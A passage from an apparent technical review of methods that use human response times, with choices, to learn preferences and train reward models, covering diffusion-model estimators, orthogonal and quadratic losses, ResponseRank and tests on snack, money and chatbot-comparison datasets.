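The second drawback is probably more serious. Dividing the choice-only weight by the mean decision time gives the information per unit of decision time, which is 1 for equal options and 0.005 for a gap of 4. For the same difference in features, close pairs are therefore still a better use of time, if the learner can find them. With response times, the learner no longer has to look for them, because every pair gives exactly 1 unit of information per unit of decision time. Non-decision time gives close pairs a mild advantage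 again, because a quick decision takes almost as much reading and key-pressing as a slow one. If the non-decision time t0 is 0.5 seconds and a = 1, each second of the person's time gives 0.67 units of information at a gap of zero and 0.33 at a gap of 4.

### Tests on simulated people

The first test used artificial problems with ten options and five features. Li and colleagues varied the boundary and the strength of the preferences, and for each combination simulated each of 100 random problems 100 times. Each simulated person answered 50 questions, regardless of how long the answers took.

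When the learner used only choices, stronger preferences at first made the best option easier to find, because it stood out more from the others. Beyond a certain strength, the error rate rose again because almost every answer was predictable. Asking mostly about close pairs helped at moderate strengths, but in this test the learner could identify those pairs because it knew the true weights. The estimator that also used decision times did better than both choice-only methods, especially when preferences were strong. When preferences were weak, the times added little but did no harm.

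The second test used data from three experiments in which people chose food. For each participant, Li and colleagues estimated the weights, the boundary and the non-decision time, and then used the fitted diffusion model to simulate that person's answers to new questions.

| Dataset | People | Task | Options in each simulated problem | Mean a | Mean t0 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food gambles | 42 | Choose between two gambles, each with an equal chance of two foods | 31 to 95 | 1.44 | 0.75 |
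| Clithero's snacks | 31 | Say yes or no to a snack in place of a fixed reference snack | 17 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Krajbich and colleagues' snacks | 39 | Choose between two snacks | 21 | 1.34 | 0.64 |

For the gambles, the features were the person's ratings of the two foods, the squares of those ratings, and their product. In Clithero's data, each snack had its own feature, so answers about one snack gave no information about another. In the third dataset, the options were the 21 possible ratings, each with its own feature, and the learning algorithm did not use the fact that reward rose steadily with the rating.

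Each method ran 300 times per simulated person and budget. In all three datasets, the learner that used decision times had consistently lower error rates than the one that used the same questioning strategy with choices alone. The learner that used choices alone and looked for close pairs did worse than both, now that it had to guess which pairs were close and wait for the slower answers.

Two other estimators did not perform as consistently well. One ran a linear regression on the log-odds of the choices for each pair. The other used the revealed drift with a constant boundary, which combines the log-odds with the ratio, as Chiong and colleagues had done. Both have trouble with unanimous answers, for which the log-odds are infinite. The usual remedy counts half an answer as having gone the other way, but then two unanimous answers give log-odds of 1.1 and twenty give 3.7, so the estimate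 depends heavily on how often the learner asked. The revealed drift still works when a person's caution varies between pairs, but the simulations did not test this because the simulated people were equally cautious throughout.

### When the non-decision time is unknown

Li and colleagues also tried the estimator on whole response times, treating t0 as zero. The error rates were about the same, even though ignoring t0 makes strong preferences look much too weak.

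But the order is still right, and the learner only has to find the top option. If t0 is constant, the ratio always increases with the gap, however large t0 is. So when every snack is compared with the same reference, as in Clithero's data, ignoring t0 cannot change the ranking, given enough answers. In the other two datasets, the learner compared many different pairs, so ignoring t0 could change the ranking, and the simulations are the only evidence that the distortion does little harm.

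The result doesn't apply to raters who read text, because their reading time varies from pair to pair. The simulated non-decision time (t0) varied only from person to person.

### What the simulations leave untested

The simulations took realistic weights, boundaries and non-decision times from human data, but generated the answers to the learner's questions from the same model that justifies the estimator. That model has a constant boundary, a starting point midway between the boundaries and no variation in drift from trial to trial. The simulations therefore show that the method works with a realistic amount of data if people decide in this way, but not how much its performance drops if they don't. Real people in snack experiments depart from the basic model in several ways, such as choosing faster when both options are good.

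Repeated questions are another difficulty. The estimator treats 20 answers to the same pair as 20 separate decisions, but a real person would remember the earlier answers and might repeat them quickly without thinking again. These fast, identical answers would look like a very strong preference.

For the two snack datasets, Li and colleagues also tuned the number of options each method eliminates per phase, using the same simulated people as in the final comparison. The comparison is fair because every method was tuned this way, but a real system couldn't be tuned on its user beforehand and would probably make more errors.

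The researchers stress that response times may be unreliable when people work online and their attention wanders, and they suggest tracking eye movements to detect this. They also warn that using response times could disadvantage people who respond slowly, and say companies should ask for consent before recording this data.

They conjecture that response times would help under other models too, because choice probabilities level off under almost any plausible choice rule when preferences are strong. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also learns from the ratio of average choice to average response time, but it assumes only that the ratio is finite and follows some function from a known family, which need not come from a diffusion process.

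### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum of features cannot represent a preference for moderately sweet snacks unless someone adds the square of sweetness as a feature. A Gaussian process doesn't need that extra feature. It is a probability distribution over functions, usually set up so that similar options tend to have similar rewards. The learner updates this distribution after each answer, which gives it an estimate of every option's reward and a measure of its uncertainty. Researchers already used Gaussian processes to model preferences and perception, but the leading versions learned only from choices.

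In an early version of their work, Shvartsman, Letham and Keeley (2023), in *Response Time Improves Choice Prediction and Function Estimation for Gaussian Process Models*, explain why response times are hard to add. The learner needs the probability of each observed choice and time, and it needs to know how that probability changes as the reward function changes. In the basic diffusion model, the probability density of making choice c at decision time t is

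exp(acv − v²t/2) × (π/(4a²)) × Σ k sin(kπ/2) exp(−k²π²t/(8a²))

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Their solution replaces the diffusion model's distribution of response times with a standard skewed distribution that has three adjustable parameters and a much simpler formula. According to Li and colleagues, the method chooses these parameters by matching moments, which are quantities such as the mean and the variance. The diffusion model has exact formulas for both, so the learner can calculate how a small change in the reward function would alter the fit.

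The final version, *Response Time Improves Gaussian Process Models for Perception and Preferences* (Shvartsman, Letham and colleagues, 2024), adds a second approach, which stacks Gaussian process models on top of one another and doesn't use the approximation to the diffusion model. Shvartsman and colleagues tested the models on three datasets of human responses, covering both judgments of a stimulus and preferences. The models with response times estimated the underlying values and predicted unseen choices better than the models they were compared with.

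This is a harder test than the simulations of Li and colleagues, because the choices and times came from real people, who may not follow the diffusion model. The predictions of unseen choices are more direct evidence, because no one can observe a person's underlying values. But Shvartsman and colleagues used data that others had collected or that a fixed procedure supplied, and did not use their estimates to choose the next question. Li and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, so that a learner could choose its questions without assuming that reward is a weighted sum.

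## Training reward models on choices and times, 2025

The learner in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* relied on the ratio E[c]/E[T], which takes several answers per pair to estimate. Datasets for training neural reward models usually have only one answer per pair. Reward models handle this for choices by pooling similar pairs, and the same approach could work for response times.

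A developer could train a second network to predict the mean decision time m of each pair, and then look for a reward function whose gaps v minimise

(c − vm)²

Sawarni and colleagues call this the naive loss. They set a = 1 in their main analysis. For a single pair, the average loss is lowest at v = E[c]/m, which is the true gap if m is right. Any error in m biases the learned reward. If m is 25% too high, the estimated gap is 20% too low. The mean time, tanh(v)/v, is also hard to learn, because even when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the mean time is a nonlinear function of that sum.

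Using the observed time T in place of m biases the estimate toward zero. The loss (c − vT)² is lowest at v = E[c]E[T]/E[T²], because squaring gives slow decisions too much influence. For a true gap of 2, the estimate is 1.39.

### How the orthogonal loss cancels errors

The solution that Sawarni and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds a correction to the naive loss:

(c − (T − m)u − vm)²

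Here u is a rough first estimate of the reward gap. Training has two stages:

1. Fit u to the choices alone with the usual logistic loss, and train a network to predict the decision time m from the pair.
2. Keep u and m fixed, and train the reward model's gaps v to minimise the new loss.

The developer can use half the data for each stage, so that noise in the first stage is independent of noise in the second. Alternatively, the developer can split the data into several parts and, for each part, fit u and m on the others. Using all the data in both stages is simpler but weakens the theoretical guarantee.

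To see what the correction does, let v₀ and m₀ be the true gap and mean time for a pair, and let the first-stage estimates be u = v₀ + ε and m = m₀ + δ. Averaged over answers, c is v₀m₀ and T − m is −δ. The loss is therefore lowest when

vm = v₀m₀ + δ(v₀ + ε) = v₀m + δε

and dividing by m gives

v = v₀ + δε/m

The two errors affect the result only through their product, so an error in one estimate has no effect if the other estimate is exactly right. Under the naive loss, the error would be −v₀δ/m, which is proportional to δ. Statisticians call a loss Neyman-orthogonal when small errors in the auxiliary estimates have no first-order effect on the quantity of interest.

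Suppose the true gap is 2, so the true mean time is 0.48, and the first stage estimates the gap as u = 1.5 and the mean time as m = 0.6, both about 25% off. The naive loss then gives a gap of 1.61, and the orthogonal loss gives 1.90.

The product is small only if neither error is very large, and choices alone give a poor value of u when preferences are strong. Sawarni and colleagues also suggest setting m = tanh(u)/u, a shortcut that avoids the second network. If u is 1.5, the shortcut gives a final gap of 1.90, as good as the result with the separate estimate. But a run of unanimous choices could easily push u up to 4, and the shortcut then gives m = 0.25 and a final gap of only 0.14. With the same u, a separately trained network that predicts m = 0.5 would give a final gap of 2.07. Learning the mean times from the observed times therefore seems safer when raters mostly agree.

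### How the error grows with the size of the reward

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues derive the variance of the estimated weights when there are many answers. The orthogonal loss never gives a larger variance than choices alone. For n answers about pairs with the same gap v, its variance is v/(n tanh(v)), which grows in proportion to v when v is large. The variance from choices alone is cosh²(v)/n, which grows exponentially.

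The size of the advantage depends on which pairs are in the data. The table assumes one feature and a = 1, and shows the variance of the feature's estimated weight multiplied by the number of answers. In the first two rows, the options in every pair differ by one unit of the feature. In the last two, the difference is spread evenly between zero and one unit.

| Reward gaps in the data | Choices alone | Orthogonal loss |
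|---|---|---|
| All equal to 4 | 746 | 4.0 |
| All equal to 8 | 2,200,000 | 8.0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 4 | 79 | 9.6 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 8 | 620 | 21 |

Doubling the reward multiplies the choice-only variance by about 3,000 when every gap is large, but only by about 8 when the gaps are spread out. A varied dataset always includes some close pairs on which raters disagree, and logistic regression can learn the weight from those. The exponential growth applies to datasets with few close pairs. Two answers from the same language model to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so the gain in ordinary RLHF may be closer to the last two rows than to the first two.

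These formulas also apply only once the first stage is accurate. With the shortcut, both u and m come from logistic regression, whose error can grow exponentially with the reward, so the number of answers needed to reach that accuracy may grow exponentially too.

For neural networks and other flexible reward functions, Sawarni and colleagues prove a bound on the error after a finite number of answers. This bound is close to the one for a learner that knows every mean decision time in advance, plus a term for the first-stage errors that shrinks faster than the errors themselves. The proof requires a cap on decision times, which a developer would probably want anyway because raters sometimes take breaks in the middle of a question.

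### Tests on simulated raters

All the decision times in the experiments came from a simulated diffusion process. In the first experiment, the true reward was a weighted sum of 5 or 10 features, and the options were random points at a fixed distance from the origin. The error of the choice-only estimate rose rapidly as the true weights grew. The orthogonal loss consistently did better than the naive loss and choices alone. In the second experiment, the true reward functions were random neural networks with 10 inputs, and Sawarni and colleagues tested the learned rewards on 3,000 new pairs.

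The third experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts by several models. The experimenters treated PickScore, a reward model for images, as the true reward, and simulated both choices and times from the difference in its scores instead of using people's actual choices. The learner was a small network whose inputs were numerical summaries of the prompt and image from CLIP, an existing model. On 10,000 new pairs, the orthogonal loss again gave lower errors than the other two losses. The images and prompts were realistic, but the simulated raters followed the diffusion model exactly, with a known boundary and no trial-to-trial variation.

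Another experiment with random neural networks varied the boundary, which the learner was assumed not to know. The learner instead estimated v/a, using a slightly different orthogonal loss with a rough estimate of the average choice in place of u. Regret measures the reward lost when the learner picks the worse option of a pair. After training on 2,000 pairs, the results at the lowest and highest boundaries were as follows.

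| | Choices alone | Naive loss | Orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, a = 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Mean squared error, a = 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| Regret, a = 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Regret, a = 2.5 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Raising the boundary from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the choice-only error by about half, because more cautious raters choose more predictably, but it increased the orthogonal loss's error by only 10%. The correction mattered much less for picking the better option. It made no difference to regret at the lowest boundary, and at the highest the naive loss already achieved almost nine tenths of the improvement over choices alone. The orthogonal loss helps mainly with estimating the sizes of the gaps, which is harder than getting their signs right.

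Sawarni and colleagues also describe a version for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they leave testing it to future work.

### Does a wrong non-decision time matter?

The loss uses the decision time T, but a developer records T + t0 and has to subtract an estimate of t0. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat t0 as constant for pictures, but that for text it may depend on what the rater has to read. They argue that errors in the estimate do little damage. An estimate that is off by s shifts m by s, and because the loss is insensitive to small errors in m, they conclude that the error in the reward is at best proportional to s².

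This argument seems to be wrong. The cancellation works because the loss compares m with the observed times and corrects for the difference. If the developer subtracts too little, both T and m are too large by s, so T − m still averages zero and there is nothing to correct. What remains is the naive loss with the wrong mean time, which gives

v = v₀m₀/(m₀ + s)

For a true gap of 2, leaving 0.05 seconds of non-decision time in the response times gives an estimate of 1.81, and leaving in 0.1 seconds gives 1.66. Doubling the mistake nearly doubles the error, from 0.19 to 0.34, whereas a second-order error would have quadrupled. The orthogonal loss gives the same formula here as the plain ratio E[c]/E[T], which shrinks strong preferences more than weak ones, so it offers no extra protection against this mistake.

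The shortcut m = tanh(u)/u makes matters worse. It takes m from the choices, so the extra time appears in T but not in m, and the correction treats it as a sign that the preference is weak. Even if u is exactly right, the result is

v = v₀(1 − s/m₀)

If half a second of reading time is left in the response times, the learner estimates a true reward gap of 0.5 as 0.23, a gap of 2 as −0.07 and a gap of 4 as −4.0. It would reverse the strongest preferences, even though the choices alone gave the right answer. A developer using this version to train on text would need a good estimate of reading time for every pair.

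### A loss that needs no mean times

In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan avoid estimating the mean time at all. For each answer, they minimise

Tg²/2 − cg

Here g is the ratio of expected choice to expected time that the model predicts for the pair. In the diffusion model, g = v/a. The observed time T is not squared, so averaging over answers turns it into E[T] without anyone having to estimate E[T]. Completing the square then gives

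E[T]g²/2 − E[c]g = ½E[T](g − E[c]/E[T])² − E[c]²/(2E[T])

The last term doesn't depend on g, so the average loss is lowest when g equals the true ratio. When no reward function in the chosen family matches the ratio for every pair, the learner finds the closest fit, giving slower pairs more weight.

The naive loss is closely related. Expanding (c − gm)² and dividing by 2m gives mg²/2 − cg plus a term that doesn't involve g. Since m is no longer squared, the observed time can replace it.

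The derivative of the loss with respect to g is Tg − c. Suppose the model predicts g = 2 and the rater picks the first option. If the decision took less than 0.5, training raises g. If it took longer, training lowers g, because a preference that strong should have produced a faster choice. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, always raises the estimated gap when the rater picks the first option.

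This loss also resolves a difficulty from a presentation by Sawarni and colleagues, who judged it intractable to fit the full probability of each decision time because the formula contains an infinite sum. Echenique and colleagues show that v appears only in the factor exp(acv − v²T/2), not in the sum. Estimating v when a is known therefore doesn't require the sum, and maximum likelihood reduces to minimising v²T/2 − acv, which is a² times the quadratic loss.

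If raters follow the basic diffusion model with a known boundary, the quadratic loss makes the best possible use of a large dataset. In the one-feature example, with gaps spread evenly from 0 to 4, the variance is 8.4 under the quadratic loss and 9.6 under the orthogonal loss. With gaps up to 8, the variances are 16 and 21. The quadratic loss is also simpler, since it needs no first stage, but it is as vulnerable as the orthogonal loss to a wrong non-decision time. Neither paper tests the two losses on the same data.

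Echenique and colleagues emphasise that the error of their method falls as 1/n, where n is the number of answers. In their theorem, this is the squared error in the drift, averaged over pairs like those in the data, for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The typical error in the drift therefore falls as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many answers. Logistic regression on choices has the same rate but a different constant factor, which can become enormous when most preferences are strong. The theorem also holds when some features hardly ever differ between options. Those features' weights may then be inaccurate, but this has little effect on the predicted drift for typical pairs.

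### Random starting points and races

The method requires only a formula for the ratio under the model. If the starting point varies randomly around zero, the ratio is still v/a, so the same loss works. Maximum likelihood, unlike this loss, requires the distribution of starting points, and it is intractable even when that distribution is uniform. The starting point must still average zero, so a developer would have to randomise the order in which raters see the two outputs.

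Echenique and colleagues also apply the method to a race like Brown and Heathcote's, but one in which the speeds and the distances to the threshold are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms are Gaussian. If the reward r of an option is the average logarithm of its speed, the average choice is

E[c] = 2Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(4 − 2ρ)) − 1

where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two speeds. This is Thurstone's rule once more. The mean time is

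E[T] = exp(k − (r₁ + r₂)/2) J(r₁ − r₂)

where k is a constant and J is a function of the reward difference and ρ. Dividing the first formula by the second gives g, and a computer can then search for the rewards that minimise the loss, though it may get stuck at a solution that isn't the best.

In this model, g depends on the sum of the rewards as well as their difference. Adding 1 to both rewards leaves the choices unchanged but makes decisions 2.7 times as fast, so g becomes 2.7 times as large. A learner that assumed the diffusion model would wrongly infer a much stronger preference. The loss recovers the ratio whatever process produced the data, but inferring the reward from the ratio still requires the right model of the rater.

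### Money now or money later

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on real choices and response times that Amasino and colleagues published in 2019. One hundred people each made about 141 choices between a smaller sum today and $10 later. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, which reuses the data, reports that the smaller sum ranged from 50 cents to $9.50 and the delay from one day to a year.

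For each person, Echenique and colleagues fitted three models to the first 100 choices and used them to predict the remaining 40 or so. The reward of an option was a weighted sum of the money and the delay, so each model had only two weights to learn. The average error rates were:

| Model | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model, choices and times | 6.3% |
| Diffusion model, choices only | 7.5% |
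| Log-normal race, choices and times | 12.2% |

The choice-only model is ordinary logistic regression. Adding times removed about one error in six, or half an error per person over 40 predictions. The improvement is small, but it comes from real people, whose decisions may not follow the diffusion model, whereas Sawarni and colleagues simulated raters who do follow it. Some of the predictions were very easy because two people always chose the same kind of option. The race model's poor result is weaker evidence against race models in general because Echenique and colleagues fixed two of its constants at zero, though they say other settings didn't help much.

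They also used the fitted diffusion model to predict the mean and standard deviation of the response time for each test choice, and found that 95% of the observed times were within one standard deviation of the mean. They regard this as accurate, but if the model were right, only about 75% to 83% of times would be in that range for values of av between 0 and 4. Real response times therefore varied less than the model predicted, possibly because it treats the whole response time as decision time. Reading the amounts and pressing a key probably take a similar time on every trial, which raises the mean without adding much variation.

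Response times also changed the estimates of how patient people are. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the proportion of its value that a reward keeps when it is delayed by one unit of time. With weights w₁ on money and −w₂ on delay, Echenique and colleagues calculate it as exp(−w₂/w₁). If a day's delay is as bad as losing 2 cents, the factor is exp(−0.02), or 0.98 per day. For almost 90% of the people, the factor was larger when the model used response times, which means that choices alone made them look less patient. (The paper says at one point that a smaller factor means more patience, but the formula implies the opposite.)

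Echenique and colleagues conclude that the standard method slightly underestimates discount factors, since the model with times also predicts choices better. Another explanation is that the reward function is too simple. It treats every extra day of waiting as equally bad, while many people mind the first week more than the last week of a year. Logistic regression learns almost entirely from close decisions, whereas the quadratic loss also learns from how quickly people make easy ones. If the true effect of delay is curved, the two methods will fit straight lines to different parts of the curve, and their discount factors will differ even if both use the right model of the rater.

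## Response times of people who compare language-model answers, 2025 and 2026

Most studies in which response times improved predictions of people's choices had people choose between snacks, gambles or sums of money, which took only a few seconds. A rater comparing two chatbot answers may first have to read several hundred words. Kaufmann and colleagues tested response times from such raters and found almost no sign that a quick choice meant a strong preference.

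### Learning from the order of response times

The orthogonal loss uses decision times in seconds, so any reading time the developer doesn't subtract distorts the learned rewards. ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as one rater's answers about texts of similar length. It assumes that faster answers in a group tend to reflect stronger preferences. It never compares a fast reader's times with a slow reader's, and a constant non-decision time has no effect because it doesn't change the order.

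To train a reward model, a developer sorts the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest. Let s₁ to sₖ be the reward gaps that the model predicts for them, each equal to the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. ResponseRank adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero to the end of the list and treats the list as a ranking under the Plackett-Luce model. The loss is

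L = Σⱼ log( (exp(sⱼ) + exp(sⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(sₖ) + 1) / exp(sⱼ) )

where j runs from 1 to k. The 1 stands for the imaginary comparison, since exp(0) = 1. Every real comparison should rank above it, which pushes the model to score the chosen option above the rejected one. If the group contains only one comparison, the loss is log(1 + exp(−s₁)), the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix answers that have response times with answers that don't.

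Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate the method with four comparisons. The last column of the table gives the probability that the Plackett-Luce model ranks each comparison next, given that the faster ones are already ranked.

| Comparison | Response time (seconds) | Predicted gap | Probability of coming next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
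| 4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Imaginary | none | 0 | 1 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.043, so the loss is 3.15. A step of training would raise the gap for the fastest comparison and lower it for the slowest, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would raise all four. (Comparisons 2 and 3 took equally long. In practice the method puts ties in separate lists.)

The order of two response times is a noisy measure of which preference is stronger, even for an ideal rater. In the basic diffusion model with a = 1, a rater decides a pair with a gap of 2 faster than a pair with a gap of 0.5 only 71% of the time. The method also treats every choice as correct, so it ranks a quick mistake at the top, as a strong preference for the worse option.

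### Simulated raters who differ in speed

In the simulations, a random neural network determined the true rewards, and each run trained a small reward model on only 50 comparisons. The comparisons fell into five groups, as if from five raters, and a random factor made response times much longer in some groups than in others.

Kaufmann and colleagues simulated three kinds of rater. The first never erred and had response times that depended exactly on the reward gap. The second made Bradley-Terry choices with noisy response times, and the third followed a diffusion process. The last two picked the worse option about 8% of the time. They also fitted a regression that assumed a response time of 10/(1 + |gap|) for every rater. The simulation used the same formula to generate average response times for the first two kinds of rater, before random factors changed them. The table shows how often each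 method correctly predicted the choice in new pairs, averaged over 100 runs.

| Simulated raters | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, shuffled times | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never err | 77.7% | 82.1% | 69.0% | 64.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 67.3% | 64.8% |
| Diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% | 71.4% |

ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% of the comparisons to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all 50 comparisons. It also estimated preference strength better. For the raters who never made errors, the correlation between true and estimated gap sizes rose from 0.53 to 0.67. For the diffusion raters, whose response times are a noisier signal, it rose only from 0.50 to 0.56.

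The regression did worse than Bradley-Terry because it treated slow groups as having weak preferences. When all groups were equally fast, the regression's formula was correct for the first two kinds of rater, and it slightly outperformed ResponseRank on them. Shuffling the response times made ResponseRank much worse than Bradley-Terry, so the method can substantially hurt performance if the times contain no information.

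### The test on MultiPref

MultiPref is a public dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of language-model answers to 5,323 prompts. Four people judged each of the roughly 10,500 pairs and said whether their preference was clear or slight. The dataset also records how long each judgement took.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgement per pair and tried several ways of ranking the comparisons. For response times, they ranked only two comparisons at a time, because short rankings had proved more robust to noise. Both comparisons came from the same rater and involved texts of similar length. The team then tested the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that checks whether reward models rate better answers higher, and averaged the scores over 30 runs.

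| Basis for the order | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| No order (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength (clear or slight) | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than a random order, and both did about 5 points worse than Bradley-Terry. On held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, response times scored 72.4% and random order 72.2%.

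Using rater agreement raised the score by 3.0 points. The method then matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four raters, so it required nearly three times as many judgements in total. Using the same agreement scores as target probabilities in the Bradley-Terry loss added only 0.5 points, which could be chance, so the extra opinions alone do not explain the gain.

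But low agreement doesn't always mean weak preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, another dataset with several raters per pair. In 24% of its pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a clear preference.

The gain of 0.6 points from stated strength was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). About a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different stated strength, so the method could not rank them. Raters' reports of strength are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

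### Why the times did not help

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's raters had too many tasks besides choosing an answer. They also stated how strong their preference was, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and gave reasons. The recorded time covers all of this, so a rater with a strong preference might choose at once and then spend a minute explaining the choice.

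A simpler form would remove this problem, but response times would still include reading time. For a typical MultiPref rater, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement, the best available measure of preference strength. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement was only −0.05. Raters agreed slightly less on longer texts, so part of the small apparent link between speed and preference strength was due to length.

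Response time can depend more on the amount of material than on anything else. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025), five people judged which of two traffic simulations looked more realistic. They took 0.7 seconds on average when the scene had one road user and 42.1 seconds when it had 80.

Even unexplained variation in reading time can hide the link between preference strength and response time. If the unit of time is a second and reading adds a random time with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the diffusion rater who decides the stronger of two preferences faster 71% of the time has a shorter total response time for it only about 52% of the time. The link would be clearer if decisions were slower, but reading times for long answers probably vary by much more than 5 seconds.

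The raters' preferences may also have been too weak for response times to add much. About a quarter of the judgements were ties, which Kaufmann and colleagues discarded, and slight preferences outnumbered clear ones. In the diffusion model, response times add little information beyond the choices when reward gaps are small. Agreement among four people is also an imperfect measure of how strongly any one of them felt, so response speed may be somewhat more closely related to preference strength than the correlations indicate.

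### Reading and deciding overlap

People who compare long answers don't seem to finish reading before they start deciding, although the diffusion model assumes they do by treating reading as non-decision time. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare ten pairs of chatbot answers each, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurry except where the person held the mouse, so the mouse's path showed what they were reading.

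Many people skipped the ends of answers, and they skipped more of the answer they went on to reject. Reading time therefore depends partly on preference. Suppose a rater needs 40 seconds to read each of two answers in full, but stops halfway through one because it is clearly bad and chooses immediately. The response time is 60 seconds. A developer who estimates reading time from text length would subtract 80 seconds and get a decision time of −20 seconds.

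People went back to something they had already read in 54% of trials. They returned to the chosen answer more often than to the rejected one (38% versus 25%), and usually looked at the chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues think this was a final check. If so, the response time also includes time after the decision, as it seems to in the snack experiments.

There was some sign that harder choices take longer, as the diffusion model predicts. People who disagreed with each other spent about 7% more time per word than people who agreed, a comparison that largely accounts for text length. Going back and forth between the two answers was more common among people who disagreed, while rereading in general was more common among those who agreed. A slow response can therefore reflect either hesitation or care. The sizes of these effects may also differ in ordinary reading, since several people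 said that using the mouse slowed them down.

### Fast readers and tired raters

Response times can differ widely between readers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared the same 60 pairs of stories, each about 450 words long, and answered six questions about each pair. The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest took 418. A learner that ranked all the students' answers together by response time would treat most of the fastest student's preferences as strong.

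That student was an English major and a professional reader, and worked at a steady pace. A developer might still suspect skimming, because 900 words in 108 seconds is 500 words a minute, even if the student spent no time on the questions. Leaving out this student's answers changed the results by 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as leaving out some of the much slower students. Removing every very fast rater would therefore discard some good data.

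Raters also change over time. Three of the seven students reported fatigue, and one of them thought it had affected their answers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets. They sped up most after the first batch, while their agreement stayed stable, so the early speed-up looks more like practice than carelessness. Agreement fell most sharply later, after their speed had levelled off. They took about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. Labelling single tweets is a different task from comparing answers, but if practice also speeds up people who compare answers, ResponseRank could overestimate the strength of a rater's later preferences relative to earlier ones. Grouping comparisons by session as well as by rater would reduce this error.

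Interruptions distort ResponseRank less than they distort methods that use times in seconds. If a rater takes a ten-minute phone call during a comparison, that comparison moves to the bottom of its list. In a loss that multiplies each comparison by its response time, the same comparison could outweigh dozens of ordinary ones unless the developer caps the times.

### Disengaged raters

A bored rater may answer quickly because they don't care about the result. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (Wang and Zaman, 2016) compared 42 students supervised by a researcher with 164 unsupervised online workers. Both groups chose between pairs of films, musicians, mathematicians or famous places. According to the paper's summary table, which conflicts with its text on some figures, the workers took 2.11 seconds on average and the students took 3.18. The less popular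 option in a pair got 30% of the workers' choices and 21% of the students'.

Wang and Zaman conclude that the workers were less engaged and chose more randomly. Differences in taste could explain part of the gap, because the percentages measure disagreement between people rather than each person's consistency. The workers also took two polls that the students did not. In both groups, people took longer over pairs that divided opinion, but the correlation was weaker among the workers (0.35, versus 0.74 among the students).

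If disengagement lowers a rater's boundary in the diffusion model, the rater's answers become faster and less reliable. A reward learner that treats fast answers as strong preferences will then assign the largest reward gaps to the least reliable answers. ResponseRank avoids this error when one rater is always careless and another always careful, but not when the same rater's attention varies.

Wang and Zaman instead estimate each person's engagement. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability of picking an option, a person with disengagement ε picks it with probability

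(p + ε) / (1 + 2ε)

At ε = 0 this is the Bradley-Terry model, and as ε grows the choice approaches a coin flip. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the probability is 0.7. Setting ε to 1/18 for everyone gives the rule that Christiano and colleagues used for raters who answer at random 10% of the time. In Wang and Zaman's model, ε also affects how long a person takes to decide, so response times help distinguish a disengaged person from one who likes both options about equally. The model fitted their data better than traditional models of choice alone.

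### Data for a better test

Newer methods for learning from response times still rely on simpler choices. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained a language model to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples of their choices. In data on food gambles, given 16 examples per person, the model correctly predicted 70.5% of new people's further choices when the examples included response times and 63.1% when they didn't. Sun, Xu and Wei caution that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

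Public datasets of people comparing chatbot answers include MultiPref and PreferRead. MultiPref gives one total time per judgement, while PreferRead, by de Langis and colleagues, records time word by word. Researchers could use PreferRead to separate the first reading of each answer from later rereading and test which best predicts agreement. It has only about 3,000 judgements, ten per person, so it would be hard to train a large reward model on it. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend testing response times on datasets where raters only choose an answer and don't also have to explain or grade their choice.

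## Averaging over anonymous raters who disagree, 2026

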